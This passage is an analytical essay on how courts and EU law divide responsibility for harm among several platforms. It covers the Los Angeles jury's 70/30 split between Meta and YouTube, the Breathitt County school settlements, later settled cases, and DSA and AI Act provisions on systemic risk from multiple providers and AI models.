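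The companies also blamed her home life. An attorney's analysis of the case notes that a negligent party can be liable without being the sole cause, so a difficult childhood did not rule out liability (Thomson Reuters, 2026). The jury's form had no line for her home life, so the 70 and 30 per cent are only shares of the responsibility placed on the two companies. They don't measure how much of her depression came from social media.

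TikTok and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, were also defendants but settled before the trial. California law lets jurors assign a share of non-economic damages to a company that has settled, if a remaining defendant offers evidence of that company's fault. Daily Journal's *Judge lets social media firms keep key defenses in youth suits* (2025) reports that Judge Kuhl refused in October 2025 to strike the companies' defences, which preserved their right to argue about apportionment. But the verdict form listed only Meta and YouTube and required their percentages to total 100, so jurors could not give TikTok or Snap a share. It is unclear why the form left them out. Meta and YouTube may not have asked to include them, or may have had too little evidence against them.

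This affects whether the verdict can be quoted as a measure of influence. Suppose the jurors, if allowed, would have assigned 20 per cent to TikTok and 10 per cent to Snap, and kept the same ratio between Meta and YouTube. Meta's share would then have been 49 per cent and YouTube's 21 per cent. As with the Shapley value, someone had to choose the players before anyone could assign shares. The mock jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' study also moved fault to the remaining parties when they learned that one party couldn't bear any.

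The evidence gave jurors several reasons to assign Meta more of the responsibility. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) describes internal Meta documents about attracting children before their teens. According to one memo, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps. Kaley testified about beauty filters and checking her likes in the school bathroom, and her lawyers unrolled a 35-foot collage of selfies she had posted on Instagram. Meta emphasised the abuse recorded in her medical files. According to PBS's *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial*, YouTube's lawyers focused on how she had used YouTube and argued that it isn't social media.

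Some of the evidence could have supported a larger share for YouTube. Kaley started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. If YouTube had given her compulsive habits without which Instagram would have done her no harm, Dehez and Ferey's formula would assign YouTube half of the harm that Instagram added. The jurors gave no reasons for their percentages, so it is unclear whether they considered this. The form used the word "responsibility", which could mean causal contribution, blame or some mixture, and one juror told reporters that they had wanted the companies "to feel it".

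The jury also only narrowly agreed on the split. Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design* reports that jurors voted 10–2 on negligence and 9–3 on damages and apportionment. A civil verdict in California needs nine of twelve jurors, so one more dissenter would have left the percentages undecided. During more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jurors told the judge they were struggling to agree about one of the defendants.

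Both companies asked Judge Kuhl to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. YouTube argued that the case attacked protected speech and that there was too little evidence for punitive damages (*Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case*, 2026). Neither argument depends on whether 30 per cent was the right share. She denied the motions on 9 June (inferred from MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta filed a notice of appeal in the second week of July (Los Angeles Times, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube filed its own less than a week later (Associated Press, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing a jury verdict*, 2026). The arguments on appeal were to follow in later filings. No court appears to have ruled on either appeal by early November 2026.

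### The Breathitt school settlements

A Kentucky case came closer to addressing harm across a population. Breathitt County School District, which has about 1,600 students, accused four companies of addicting students to their platforms and leaving schools to pay for the consequences. It wanted more than $60 million, mostly for a 15-year mental health programme. All four companies settled in the weeks before a trial planned for June 2026. Miami Herald's *Social media companies pay $27 million to settle Kentucky school district's lawsuit* gives the settlement sums, which became public under Kentucky's open records law.

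| Company | Breathitt payment | Percentage of the payments | Percentage in the Los Angeles verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $9 million | 33 | 70 |
| Snap | $8 million | 30 | not on the form |
| TikTok | $8 million | 30 | not on the form |
| YouTube | $2.01 million | 7 | 30 |

The amounts in the third column don't measure the four platforms' shares of the harm, because no judge or jury decided them and the companies denied the claims. A company that settles is paying to avoid the risk of losing at trial. Suppose one company thinks it has a 40 per cent chance of losing $20 million at trial, and another thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of losing $10 million. Each would also spend $2 million on the trial. Both should be willing to pay up to $10 million to settle, although the first expects to owe twice as much in damages if it loses.

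More than 1,000 other school districts had similar cases waiting, so a company might pay extra to settle and avoid a bad precedent, or hold out for a lower figure to discourage the other districts. Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord* (2026) reports that YouTube also agreed to provide training for teachers. Its cash payment therefore understates what it gave up. Nothing made public shows how the companies arrived at their figures.

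A trial might not have divided responsibility accurately either. The district's superintendent estimated that he spent a fifth of his working time on social media problems, and a former principal said her two assistants had spent at least half of theirs. These estimates help measure the total cost, but they don't separate the time spent on fights filmed for Snapchat from the time spent on fights filmed for TikTok.

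### Later cases

The next Los Angeles cases could have let a second jury divide responsibility, but none reached a verdict. A plaintiff known as R.K.C. was due to go to trial in August 2026. Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled, and R.K.C. then withdrew the claims against Meta, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media's harms* (2026). Two other teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B., settled with TikTok and YouTube before their joint trial. Meta settled with S.J. shortly before the trial and with K.D.B. during jury selection, as The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reports. Snap, the last defendant, had planned to argue that Snapchat differs from Instagram because it is mainly a messaging service. It settled on 2 November, and Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that this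 ended the trial before the jury was complete. The New Mexico verdicts were much larger but involved only one company, Meta.

In August 2026, Meta settled claims by nearly every US state, and it owes $5 billion of the settlement only if YouTube, TikTok and Snap reach similar agreements with the states. *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026) puts the total at $17.1 billion, while The Standard's *What's the latest in US trials* (2026) puts it at up to $18 billion over ten years.

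Linking the companies' deals makes sense. Meta agreed to limit how teenagers use Instagram and Facebook. If it did so alone, some of those teenagers would presumably move to TikTok, as many adults moved to other apps when Allcott and colleagues paid them to leave Instagram. Restricting all the platforms at once removes more of the influence they duplicate. But the $5 billion is a bargaining device and doesn't measure Meta's share of the harm, which doesn't grow when TikTok signs an agreement.

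Two more school cases, from Charleston in South Carolina and Tucson in Arizona, are next. The Tucson trial is scheduled for February 2027, and the district is seeking more than $1.1 billion. If either case reaches a verdict against several companies, jurors may have to divide responsibility for harm to school budgets and to the mental health of thousands of students. The percentages they assign would be little evidence of who had changed what those students want.

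### Duties on each provider in the EU

Courts divide responsibility after harm occurs. The EU instead requires large providers to look for certain risks in advance. This avoids the need to assign each provider a percentage of responsibility, but it still requires a baseline for comparison.

Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act apply to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires each provider to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks from the design, functioning or use of its own service. The listed risks include negative effects on fundamental rights, elections, civic discourse, children and people's mental well-being. Article 35 requires each provider to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against these risks, such as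 changing a recommender system.

A change in preferences is not on the list. A feed that shifted people's political priorities might have a negative effect on civic discourse, but one that made people prefer renting to buying probably wouldn't count. The articles also don't specify what a provider should compare its service with. In version 2, a platform could assume that its rivals would carry on unchanged and report an effect of zero. If ten platforms each added one point to a ten-point shift, each could accurately report a small effect, and no provider would have to report the total.

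The Commission cannot designate very small providers, even if together they have changed the preferences of the whole population. If 1,000 feeds of equal size divided the EU's roughly 450 million people among them, each would have 450,000 users, a hundredth of the 45 million threshold.

The Act gives regulators some ways to consider several platforms together. Providers can cooperate as one of their measures under Article 35, and a board of national regulators publishes a yearly report with the Commission on the most prominent and recurrent risks. Under Article 45, the Commission can invite several very large platforms to draw up a code of conduct when a significant systemic risk concerns them all. This provision comes closest to addressing influence that is small for each provider but large in total. However, such codes are voluntary, and someone must first notice the combined risk.

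The EU's AI Act covers the models behind assistants. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models and to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level. The law presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable negative effects on society as a whole, which is broad enough to cover some collective preference shifts. But it refers to risk from a model with high-impact capabilities, so each assessment starts with a single model. A provider could also consider what happens when its model shares a slant with others, but the article doesn't expressly require this.

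Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet these duties. Every signatory must examine four risks, including harmful manipulation, which covers the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. If three companies deliberately pushed the same option, this definition could cover the conduct of each. An unintended slant that three models picked up from the same training data is hard to describe as "strategic". Signatories must also consider other possible risks to society, and a developer might identify such a slant as one, but it is largely free to decide whether to do so.

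A separate ban in Article 5 of the AI Act has a problem with overdetermination. It prohibits certain manipulative techniques that cause people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, if significant harm is likely. Suppose A and B both use such a technique on the same person, and either would have been enough to cause the decision. Each developer could argue that the person would have made the same decision because of the other system. A court would probably look for a way round this, as courts did for the two fires, but the wording alone gives each developer a defence.

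The Commission is best placed to estimate a combined effect, since it supervises both very large platforms and providers of general-purpose models. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act also lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms to study systemic risks. A team could request comparable data from several platforms and test whether their effects overlap. The team would have no equivalent right to data from an assistant that the Commission had not designated under the Act, so its results could leave out assistants' influence on people's preferences.
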